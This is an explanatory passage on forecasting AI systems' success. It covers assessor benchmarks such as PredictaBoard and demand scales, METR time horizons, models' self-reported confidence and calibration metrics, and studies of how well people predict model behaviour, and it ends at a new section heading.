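A shop that tolerates errors on 20% of the requests it accepts has to reject three of the ten, and one that tolerates errors on only 10% has to reject six. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) calls the accepted share the *predictably valid region*, which here is 70% at the 20% tolerance and 40% at the 10% tolerance.

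The curves for the six imaginary self-driving cars all start at 62.5%, because the cars have equal average performance, and then diverge. Suppose car A arrives safely on the straightest five eighths of journeys and never on the rest, a sharper pattern than in the original illustration. An assessor that is given how winding the road is can reject the most winding 37.5% of journeys and raise accuracy to 100%. If it is given only a fog reading, and fog is unrelated to bends, accuracy stays at about 62.5% however many journeys it rejects. Car F's curve would be just as flat if its failures had no pattern.

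Some evaluators reduce the curve to the area under it. For a system with accuracy $a$, the expected area is $a$ if the forecasts carry no information and $a(1-\ln a)$ if they are perfect. For the cars, these areas are 0.625 and 0.92. But a car that crashes at random on 8% of journeys also has an area of 0.92. A passenger would surely care about the difference, because she can avoid all of car A's failures by staying at home when the road is winding. The accepted share at a stated tolerance separates the two cars. At a tolerance of 5%, it is at least 62.5% for car A and zero for the car that crashes at random.

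The validity envelope is the same idea with a second condition. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines it as the largest part $\mathcal{E}'$ of the mix of cases for which

$$\text{average forecast of validity}\ge\omega\quad\text{and}\quad\text{average loss of the forecasts}\le\sigma .$$

The user chooses both limits. The first tests only the assessor's forecasts, not whether they are accurate, so an assessor that forecast 99% for every refund request would always meet it. If the agent is in fact right 90% of the time, those forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.098, and a second limit of $\sigma=0.05$ would rule them out. For car A, the envelope is roughly the straighter roads.

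Both tools work with averages, which is a safety problem because an average can hide tasks with a high risk of error. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of being right on each of 90 refund requests and a 50% chance on each of 10 others. The expected error rate is 5.9%, so a shop that tolerates 10% would let the agent handle all 100, including the 10 it has a 50% chance of getting wrong. The shop can avoid this by setting a minimum forecast probability of success for each request, provided that the assessor's probabilities are accurate.

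### The 492 pairs of PredictaBoard

Until 2025, researchers who built assessors mostly tested them on their own systems and tasks. PredictaBoard made assessors easier to compare by ranking pairs of one large language model (LLM) and one assessor. Ranking the assessors alone would favour an LLM that always fails, because its results are easy to predict.

The benchmark covers 41 LLMs: 38 open models with up to 95 billion parameters and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Pacchiardi and colleagues used the models' existing results on 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from law to physics. The assessors received only the text of each question, in one of four numerical representations. Three of these were embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for similar texts, and the fourth was based on short sequences of words. The researchers trained three kinds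 of classifier on each representation to forecast success, which gave 12 assessors per LLM and 492 LLM-assessor pairs in total.

Two scores describe an assessor on its own. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. Winkler's score is a rescaled Brier score that gives 0 to anyone who always forecasts the LLM's average accuracy and 1 to a perfect forecaster. Most pairs scored close to these baselines, some of them below. The few good ones reached an AUROC of about 0.7 and a Winkler's score of about 0.15.

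PredictaBoard uses error tolerances of 20%, 10% and 5%. At 20%, the leading LLM-assessor pairs could accept a good share of the questions, but this tolerance is easy to meet. The most accurate LLM was right 75% of the time, so its assessor only had to reduce the error rate from 25% to 20%. At 10%, the accepted share fell steeply. Below 5%, it was close to zero for every pair, so the LLMs would have been almost useless to anyone who needed that accuracy. The ranking of the pairs also changed from one tolerance to the next.

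The leading pair at 20% tolerance joined GPT-4o to an assessor, a logistic regression on OpenAI's embeddings. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that the five wrong answers with the highest forecasts of success came from short questions, many of them apparently easy, while the five right answers with the lowest forecasts came from very long questions, often about law or engineering. They attribute these misses to the LLM and consider the assessor's estimates reasonable. That is a fair reading of these cases, but any forecaster's most extreme misses will look odd. Two of the low forecasts were about 0.35 and 0.36, and about a third of such cases should succeed if the forecaster is well calibrated.

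To test the assessors on unfamiliar data, the researchers trained them on MMLU-Pro and applied them to BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 5,761 reasoning problems. The accepted shares were lower, calibration worsened most, and different pairs ranked highest. The ranking had to change in part because there were no BIG-Bench Hard results for the three GPT-4o versions, which excluded the earlier top pair. A lower accepted share can also mean that the problems were harder for the LLMs, so the drop in calibration is better evidence that the assessors themselves did worse.

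### Describing a task by what it demands

An embedding represents what a question is about, but questions about the same thing can differ in difficulty. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with PredictaBoard, replaces the embedding with a description of difficulty. It rates each question on 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 or above. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning or attention, five cover knowledge of different fields, and two cover the length of the task and how unusual it is. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess, since a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. The levels on the knowledge scales correspond roughly to stages of schooling. As a rule of thumb, on every scale, about a tenth as many people can meet each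 level as can meet the one below.

A system gets a profile on the same scales. Its ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, one would expect the system to fail because the task demands 4 on the second scale, where its ability is only 2.

Rating enough questions by hand was infeasible, so GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five of the researchers also rated a sample of 900, and GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus was 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 usually counts as good. A random forest then learned to use a question's 19 numbers to forecast whether each of 15 LLMs would answer it correctly. The comparison models were a random forest trained on simple word embeddings and an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on the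 full text of the questions. The table gives each method's AUROC, averaged over the 15 LLMs with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Assessor | New questions from known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand scales | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| LLaMA on the question text | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

On tasks like those used in training, the demand scales predict success no better than the LLaMA assessor, but they require far less computation. For each LLM, the assessor needed 300 hours of training on a GPU, while the random forest using the scales took four seconds on a laptop processor. The scales predict better on new benchmarks, where they kept most of their discrimination while the embeddings did worse than chance. The scales' calibration error, the typical gap between the forecast probability and the actual rate of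 success, rose only from 0.01 to 0.04.

These scores are far higher than PredictaBoard's 0.7, but the features explain only part of the difference, since even crude word embeddings reached 0.805 here. The collection runs from date arithmetic to olympiad mathematics, so any assessor can raise its score by learning which kinds of task the LLM fails and ranking the questions accordingly. A single exam gives an assessor less opportunity to do this.

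The researchers also filtered the questions before they began, dropping about 27% of the original 21,996. This was mostly because GPT-4o had given a question the lowest mark for clarity, objectivity or the accuracy of its answer key, or because two LLM graders disagreed about GPT-4o's answer. Real requests are not filtered this way. GPT-4o, which rated the demands and helped to grade the answers, was also the most predictable of the 15 LLMs, at 0.88. The filter on its answers may have raised its score slightly, although LLaMA-3.1-405B was close behind at 0.87.

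Forecasts for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate LLM, worsened more on new benchmarks than those for most other models. Their AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, since an assessor can hardly learn where a system fails if it seldom does. They also point to gaps in what the 20 benchmarks cover, and expect that more varied data would make forecasts as good on new tasks as on familiar ones, though this is still a hypothesis.

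The figures above come from the preprint. *Nature* published the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. Microsoft's general-audience summary, *ADeLe*, claims about 88% accuracy in forecasting the performance of models like GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1-405B, "even on tasks that are unfamiliar". That figure resembles the preprint's AUROC for the same two models on *familiar* tasks, which is a different quantity. If it is a share of correct forecasts, the baseline is high, because GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly and always forecasting success would have been right just as often.

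Other researchers have begun to reuse the scales. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of them to choose small subsets of benchmark questions, which saves computing time. Smaller tests would also help with assessors, which need new test results for every new version of a system. Pacchiardi and colleagues also mention using a single assessor that shares information across many LLMs and so needs fewer test results from each.

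### The slope of a difficulty curve

An assessor can also forecast success from a single feature of a task. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. It fits a curve to a system's results and reads off the *50% horizon*, the length of task at which the system succeeds half the time. On METR's older suite of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

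The horizons themselves measure capability. The distance between them measures something closer to predictability. If $p$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, and $t_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, the curve is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=-k\log_2\frac{t}{t_{50}}.$$

The left side, the log-odds, is 0 at a 50% chance and $\ln 4\approx 1.39$ at 80%. There are 3.42 doublings between 27 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes, so $k=1.39/3.42\approx 0.4$, which means each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by about 0.4. Both horizons must come from the same task suite, because changing the tasks can shift the whole curve.

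This slope is gentle, with a 90% chance of success at about 7 minutes and a 10% chance at about 206 hours, if the curve holds that far. In that range, someone who knows only a task's length can't confidently predict whether the system will succeed. With $k=2$ and the same 50% horizon, the range would run from 2 hours 15 minutes to about 10 hours, and a manager could simply avoid giving the system tasks longer than a morning's work.

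The slope translates directly into a Brier score. On this curve, success falls by $k\,p(1-p)$ per doubling, and $p(1-p)$ is also the expected Brier score of a forecaster who says $p$. If the tasks are spread evenly over $N$ doublings, the average score is therefore

$$\frac{p_{\text{shortest}}-p_{\text{longest}}}{kN}.$$

For tasks from six doublings below the 50% horizon to six above it (4.5 minutes to 308 hours), the average score is about 0.17 with $k=0.4$ and about 0.04 with $k=2$. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25 in both cases. Two systems with the same horizon can therefore differ fourfold in the score a forecaster can achieve from task length alone.

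A gentle slope can occur even when a system is consistent on each task, because human working time is only a rough measure of what an LLM finds hard. The system might solve one two-hour task on every attempt and another on none. On the demand scales, the slope depends heavily on which feature is chosen. In the curves of Zhou and colleagues, success falls steeply as the demand on attention rises, with little difference between the models, but much more gradually as the demand for knowledge of the social sciences rises. These slopes also depend partly on the fitting method. To ensure that every curve eventually falls, the researchers added an artificial point of zero success at level 20 and gave it half of the total weight.

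### Weak systems and weak assessors

Repeated runs help show whether forecasts are poor because the system is erratic or because the features are inadequate. Among tasks that look the same to the assessor, the Brier score of the best possible forecast is the variation between runs of the same task, which outcome consistency measures, plus the variation in success rates between tasks. Suppose the best forecast from task length alone scores 0.17, and repeated runs show that variation between runs accounts for 0.05. The other 0.12 comes from differences between tasks of equal length, and better features could remove some or all of it. If variation between runs accounted for 0.16 instead, better features could lower the score by at most 0.01, so there would be little point in looking for them.

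The features also have to be available before the user decides whether to hand the task over. An evaluator often learns how long a task takes a person by paying someone to do it, which defeats the purpose if the user wanted help with that decision. A driver at the start of a mountain road can see the fog there but not the fog at the top. At the refund desk, much depends on what the customer writes after the agent's first question. The demand scales avoid this problem when the question is complete as written, but they require 18 calls to GPT-4o, each with its own chain of reasoning, before the system under test has done anything. The four seconds of training time do not include these calls. Zhou and colleagues report that six of the scales forecast almost as well, which would cut the number of calls by two thirds.

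Which system is the most predictable depends on the assessor, so better features will not settle the question. On new benchmarks, GPT-4o has an AUROC of 0.83 with the demand scales, 0.74 with the LLaMA assessor and 0.40 with word embeddings. GPT-4o ranks first of the 15 LLMs with the demand scales but second from last with word embeddings. Babbage-002, an old model that answers a tenth of the questions correctly, moves from third from last to first.

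Pacchiardi and colleagues accept this dependence and score pairs of an LLM and an assessor, because they think an LLM is only as predictable as its assessors are good. This suits a company that buys the pair and will run the assessor every day. It suits a regulator less well, because a developer could raise its score by publishing a better assessor without changing the system.

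## The system's own confidence as a forecast

The refund agent can also serve as its own assessor. The shop asks it how likely its proposal is to be right and uses the answer as a forecast. This requires no second model or record of past cases, and the agent can draw on the whole conversation, including what the customer wrote after its first question. But a language model can produce a percentage that is unrelated to the proposal's chance of being right.

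### Where a confidence figure comes from

An evaluator can calculate confidence from the model's token probabilities, ask the model to state a percentage, or run the request several times and count how often the answers agree.

A model that is about to write "pay" or "refuse" gives each word a probability. For longer outputs, an evaluator can average the uncertainty over all the tokens. These numbers partly reflect wording, since a model may divide its probability between "pay" and "approve", which mean the same thing here. Rabanser and colleagues instead chose percentages stated by the model, because they consider this the only method available to people who use leading commercial models through standard interfaces.

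Agreement among samples predicts correctness well for some agents but not for others. The erratic refund agent has an 80% chance of being right on each request. If five runs all produce the same proposal, that proposal is right 99.9% of the time, but after a three-to-two split the majority is right only 80% of the time. The fixed agent always gets the same 20% of requests wrong, and its runs agree on those requests just as they do on the rest.

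Asking the agent how confident it is before a task helps the shop decide whether to use it at all. Asking during the task helps the shop decide whether to stop, and asking afterwards helps the clerk decide what to check.

### Calibration error, ROC area and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. To measure it, evaluators usually sort the cases into bins by confidence, for example ten bins that are each ten percentage points wide. In each bin $b$, they compare the average confidence $\bar c_b$ with the share of successes $\bar y_b$. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases $n_b$ in each bin:

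$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert\bar y_b-\bar c_b\rvert .$$

The AUROC measures discrimination here as it did for the assessors. Suppose the clerk accepts every proposal above some level of confidence and checks the rest. For each possible level, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of all right proposals that she accepts against the share of all wrong proposals that she accepts. The AUROC is the area under this curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right proposal has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. It depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving every percentage would not change it.

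The Brier score covers both properties. If $n_k$ cases share the same stated confidence $c_k$ and a share $\bar y_k$ of them succeed, while the overall success rate is $\bar y$, the score splits exactly into three terms:

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(c_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{discrimination}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{base rate}} .$$

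The last term is the score of someone who always forecasts the overall success rate. Miscalibration adds to it, and discrimination subtracts from it.

Suppose four refund agents are each right on 700 of 1,000 requests and differ only in the confidence they report:

| Reported confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every request | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 95% on every request | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
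| 90% on half, where it is right 90% of the time, and 50% on the other half, where it is right 50% of the time | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| 98% and 88% on those same two halves | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.25 |

The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the clerk choose which proposals to check. The fourth is badly overconfident, yet if she checks the half of its proposals with the lower percentage, she will see 250 of the 300 errors. The Brier score ranks the first agent above the fourth, which suits a manager who wants to know how many errors to expect but not the clerk.

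### Confidence reported after the run

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and asked the agent for its confidence after the task was over. The agent received the full record of its run and had to reply with a number from 0 to 100. If the software couldn't read a number in the reply, it substituted an estimate based on the errors during the run.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, with Anthropic's Claude models generally the strongest. Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks of τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it worsened in some of the newest models. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the two benchmarks differ because the simulated airline customer's replies hint at whether the task went well, while an agent searching the open web gets no such feedback.

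They credit the better calibration to training that reduces overconfidence. Another possible cause is that the newer models are also more accurate. An agent that always reports 95% confidence has a calibration error of 0.45 if it is right half the time, but only 0.05 if it is right 90% of the time. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence gives a deceptively low error when accuracy is high.

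The study's overall predictability score, 1 minus the Brier score, has a similar problem. An agent that reports its overall success rate as its confidence on every task gives no information about which tasks it will fail, yet it scores 0.75 if that rate is 50% and 0.91 if it is 90%.

A confidence score that the system reports after a run can't forecast that run. It is still useful at the refund desk, because the clerk reviews each proposal before any refund is paid. On τ-bench, the agents issued refunds themselves, so a low score would have come too late to stop one.

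### Forecasts before and during the work

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting it. The models attempted the tasks separately. The researchers set the reasoning budget to zero so that reasoning models couldn't solve a task in their hidden reasoning before giving a forecast. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them. Claude was the only family in which more capable models were less overconfident and better at ranking.

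The researchers then offered each model nine tasks in a row, with a $1 reward for success and a $1 penalty for failure. They chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them, and gave it the results of its earlier attempts. All the models kept forecasting success rates above 50%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did not get better at ranking the tasks, but by the fifth offer it was accepting only about half of them, and its profits rose. A model that forecasts 80% for the tasks it can do and 65% for those it can't will accept both, so its ability to rank them doesn't increase its profits until the model becomes more cautious.

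In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 longer programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. These tasks require changes to about four files on average. For each forecast, they gave a second agent built on the same model read-only access to the code. It made one forecast from the task description alone and another after seeing the finished solution.

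| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Brier score before | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Brier score after | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Brier score for always forecasting the actual success rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

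The last row is calculated from the success rates, and it scores better than every forecast in the table. A manager who knew only each agent's past success rate would have forecast better than the agents did, provided that the rate held.

In all three models, discrimination was slightly better before the work than after it. Kaddour and colleagues think a plausible-looking solution makes the reviewing agent more confident. In one case the forecast rose from 45% to 82% after the agent saw a solution that turned out to fail. However, the difference could be chance, since the 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's discrimination runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. All three models were also tested on the same 100 tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate experiments would be.

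The two studies found different trends in forecasts made during the work. Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58% at the one-quarter point of a run to 17% at the three-quarter point. It fell by 46 points on tasks the model solved and by 38 points on those it failed. Barkan and colleagues, who asked for a forecast after every tool call on 499 other programming tasks, found that all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. The studies used different models and tasks, and the forecaster was a second agent in one and the working agent in the other. A falling forecast would not have been a dependable signal to stop the run in either study.

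### Forecasts of the system's own behaviour

A model can also forecast its own actions, as well as its chance of success. The shop might ask its agent, "If a customer sent no photo of the damage, would you pay?" and compare the answer with what the agent does when such a request arrives.

The October 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues, who trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It was more accurate than a second model that they had trained to predict the first model from records of its behaviour. They concluded that a model has information about itself that its behaviour alone doesn't reveal.

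Other researchers doubt this. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that one model may be worse at predicting another because the two differ in their training data and in how they learn, which has nothing to do with self-knowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, but doesn't take this as proof that they monitor their own processing. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested whether models' self-descriptions predict their behaviour across contexts, and found no improvement in more capable models.

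The shop can compare the agent's forecasts with those of an assessor trained on the agent's log, and use whichever has the lower Brier score, without settling the dispute about introspection. If the assessor's score is lower, the agent's account of itself adds little.

### Bins, small samples and wrong answer keys

The calibration error depends on how the evaluator draws the bins. Suppose an agent reports 92% confidence on half of its requests and is always right on them, and reports 98% on the other half and is right on 90% of them. With ten bins, all the cases fall into the top one, where average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the error is 0 even though the agent is more confident on the half where it makes mistakes. With twenty bins, the two halves separate and the error is 0.08.

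The choice of bins matters because models tend to repeat a few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's answers on a general-knowledge exam clustered on values like 90, 95 and 100, and that the calibration error differed by up to about 13% between ten and twenty bins. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends bins with equal numbers of cases, but if half of all answers are "95", equalizing the bins means splitting identical forecasts arbitrarily. The choice doesn't always change the conclusion. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), models were worse calibrated in other languages than in English with either five or twenty-five bins.

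Round numbers also produce ties, which affect the AUROC. The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print counts a pair only if the success has strictly higher confidence than the failure. Taken literally, it gives an agent that always reports 70% a score of 0 instead of 0.5.

Small samples usually make calibration look worse than it is, because a gap between reported confidence and observed success rate counts as an error in either direction. If an agent reports 70% confidence on each of ten requests and its true success rate is 70%, it will still often succeed on six or eight of them, and the expected gap is 0.11. With 1,000 requests, the expected gap falls to about 0.01. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) shows the same effect in real data. Random subsets of 50 test items gave an average calibration error of 0.263, with a standard deviation of 0.038, while subsets of 500 gave an average of 0.240,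 with a standard deviation of 0.008.

The AUROC has a different weakness. Its precision depends mostly on how many times the rarer outcome occurs. GPT-5.5's accuracy on τ-bench corresponds to 16 failures in 78 runs. If its true AUROC were 0.70, a standard approximation would give a margin of error of about 0.13 either way. The real margin is probably wider, because several runs repeat the same task. A difference of 0.1 in AUROC between two models on this benchmark could easily be noise.

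Wrong answer keys make agents look overconfident. If an agent reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, but the key rejects a fifth of its correct answers, its measured accuracy is 72% and its calibration error is 0.18. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped the 24 faulty airline tasks, predictability improved for almost every agent, and calibration improved most. The wrong keys are a likely cause, but accuracy also rose, and removing any tasks that an overconfident agent fails, even hard tasks with correct keys, brings its accuracy closer to its stated confidence.

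### Training that changes only the confidence

A developer can improve these scores without improving the agent's decisions. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on text-based household tasks. At every step the agent stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed, and the training rewarded a low Brier score. Across four versions of the training, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the Brier score fell from 0.25 to about 0.05. The agent solved about a fifth of the tasks both before and after training.

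Most of that improvement came from learning the base rate. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, so an agent that reported 5.7% at every step would have a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054. In the first three steps, where success was more common, an agent that always reported the base rate would score 0.161, and the trained agents scored between 0.137 and 0.157.

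They also learned to rank a little better. Over those first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Hathidara separated two skills that this figure combines, recognising which tasks are hard and recognising which attempts at the same task are going badly. The first skill improved, with no detectable gain in the second. In a second text game, however, the agent got better at telling attempts apart in the early steps. Even good discrimination may mean little later in an attempt. Over all steps, the step number alone predicted the outcome better than the agent's confidence did, because attempts that drag on are usually failing.

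Training can also make a useful signal unreliable. Before a related round of training on recorded attempts, low token uncertainty predicted success better than the stated percentage. Afterwards, it predicted success worse than chance in two of the three environments, with AUROCs of 0.40 and 0.43. A team that monitored token probabilities would have to retest them after every update.

Simple rescaling can have a similar effect on calibration without training the agent. Kaddour and colleagues fitted a curve that converted the forecasts GPT-5.2-Codex made after the work into more realistic ones. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01, but the AUROC stayed at 0.58 because a rising curve keeps the forecasts in the same order. The rescaled forecasts are close to those of the refund agent that always reports 70%. Such an agent gives the manager a realistic error rate while conditions stay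 the same. If it still reports 70% on a sale weekend when only half of its proposals are right, its calibration error rises from 0 to 0.20.

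## How well people can anticipate the system

The clerk at the refund desk may never see the agent's confidence, but she can predict what it will do from the requests she has watched it handle. Researchers call a system simulatable to the extent that a person can predict what it will do on a given input. To measure this, they have to ask people for predictions.

### Asking for a forecast

In the basic test, an experimenter shows a person an input, asks what the system will do with it, and compares the prediction with what the system does. The experimenter can ask either what action the system will take or whether it will succeed.

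Tests also differ in what the person sees before making a prediction. In forward simulation, she sees a new input and predicts the system's response. In counterfactual simulation, she sees an input and the system's response, then predicts the response to an altered version of that input.

| | Action | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Will the agent pay this request? | Will its decision on this request be right? |
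| Counterfactual | It refused this request. Would it have paid if the customer had sent a photo? | It decided this request correctly. Would it still be right if the order were in dollars? |

The simplest score is the share of correct forecasts, which a person can inflate by always predicting the system's most common answer. A person can also do well on a counterfactual test by repeating the system's earlier answer, if most of the changes to the input don't affect that answer.

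### Observers who answer for themselves

People can also score well without thinking about the system. If a clerk and the agent agree on 85% of requests, she can forecast the agent with 85% accuracy by saying what she would do herself. But she will be wrong on every request where they disagree, and those are the ones where a correct forecast would tell her something her own judgment doesn't.

An experimenter can detect this by asking for the clerk's own decision as well as her forecast, and scoring the disagreements separately. Here are three clerks who each forecast 1,000 proposals:

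| Clerk | Right forecasts where she and the agent agree (850) | Right forecasts where they disagree (150) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives her own answer | 850 | 0 | 85% |
| Knows some of the agent's habits | 800 | 90 | 89% |
| Expects the agent to differ from her too often | 740 | 110 | 85% |

The first and third clerks have the same overall score, but the third foresees 73% of the disagreements and the first foresees none.

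Scoring disagreements separately requires a much larger test. With 85% agreement, a test of 50 requests yields only seven or eight disagreements. Estimating, to within ten percentage points, the share of disagreements that a clerk foresees takes about 96 disagreements, or 640 requests at the same agreement rate. The order of the questions may also matter, since a clerk who has just written down her own decision may be more likely to repeat it as her forecast.

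Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, addressed the problem by telling participants to guess what "the robot" would answer, even if they thought that answer was wrong, and to explain each guess in a sentence or two. These instructions probably help, but a participant who has no idea what the robot will answer may still give the answer she believes is right.

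### Explanations and altered questions

The robot in that study was GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The questions came from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Twenty-eight student volunteers, most of them frequent users of language models, saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and guessed how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. In a second phase they also saw an explanation that GPT-4 had written. Hong and Roth produced the follow-ups in seven ways and collected 100 guesses per method in each phase.

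| Follow-up question | Right without explanation | Right with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a word like "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Adds a background fact | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Written freely by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Written freely by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written freely by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Reverses an assumption | 36% | 40% |

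Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Average confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. If the guesses were independent, the margin of error on the change in accuracy would be about ±5 percentage points, so the gain could easily be chance. The explanations also always came in the second phase, after participants had had some practice. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but their human data are much stronger evidence that explanations make people more confident.

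The type of follow-up affected participants' accuracy far more than the explanation did. When the follow-up reversed an assumption, participants did worse than chance. The written guidelines may have contributed, because they listed "opposite conditions, opposite answer" as a typical pattern. GPT-4 may have kept its answer more often than that pattern implies. An experimenter who used only the follow-up types in the top three rows would report that people predict GPT-4 quite well.

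The participants' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that the follow-up directly touched on, and hurt when it included a persuasive detail with no bearing on GPT-4's next answer. Some participants switched from a right guess to a wrong one because of such a detail.

Hong and Roth also used two language models as judges in place of people. With explanations, average accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger one, but the judges could decline to guess, and a refusal counted as an error. In one typical condition, the weaker judge's accuracy rose from 48% to 81% while the share of questions it attempted rose from 57% to 91%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84% to 88%, so about 29 of the 33 points came from guessing more often. The human participants could not decline to guess. On the questions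 that both answered, the judge's guesses matched theirs only about 60% of the time, which makes it a poor substitute for them.

The judges also tended to repeat GPT-4's first answer as their forecast, which Hong and Roth call anchoring. They measured this separately for questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, and found that judges who saw an explanation repeated the wrong answers less often, by up to 30 percentage points. Hong and Roth count this as an improvement, but the task was to forecast GPT-4's answers, and a model that gets one question wrong may well get a similar one wrong in the same way. Separating the cases where GPT-4 changed its answer from those where it did not would be more informative.

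### What users think the model knows

A clerk who reviews proposals also has to judge whether a given answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared such judgments with the model's own confidence, calculated from its token probabilities. In the first experiment, 122 people read questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

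| AUROC | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| People's estimates | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

People were little better than chance at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones, although the models' token probabilities separated the two fairly well. People's estimates were also much worse calibrated than the models' confidence. On the exam questions, this was mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right.

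The choice of questions probably widened the calibration gap. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions so that the models' confidence was spread fairly evenly from low to high, and the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. In ordinary use the models would be right more often, and the same optimistic estimates would be closer to the truth. Their printed formula for the AUROC also mishandles ties in the same way as Rabanser and colleagues' formula. Applied literally, it would penalise people's round-number estimates more than token probabilities.

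Most participants also knew little about the exam subjects. When they gave their own answers after seeing the model's, they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right 39% of the time. An experienced clerk who knows the refund policy might have a much higher AUROC.

In a second experiment, with 179 people, the explanations varied in length and in how much certainty they expressed. People trusted an answer more when it began with "I am sure" than with "I am not sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, but these did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations (typically 115 words for GPT-3.5) and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

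Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording reflects its confidence by keeping only the trials in which the two happened to match. Both the calibration gap and the discrimination gap narrowed. So part of the problem lies in the text people see, which developers can change. However, people's own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. They could better tell which of the model's answers were doubtful, but they did not know the right ones.

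### Forecasting a chatbot from its instructions

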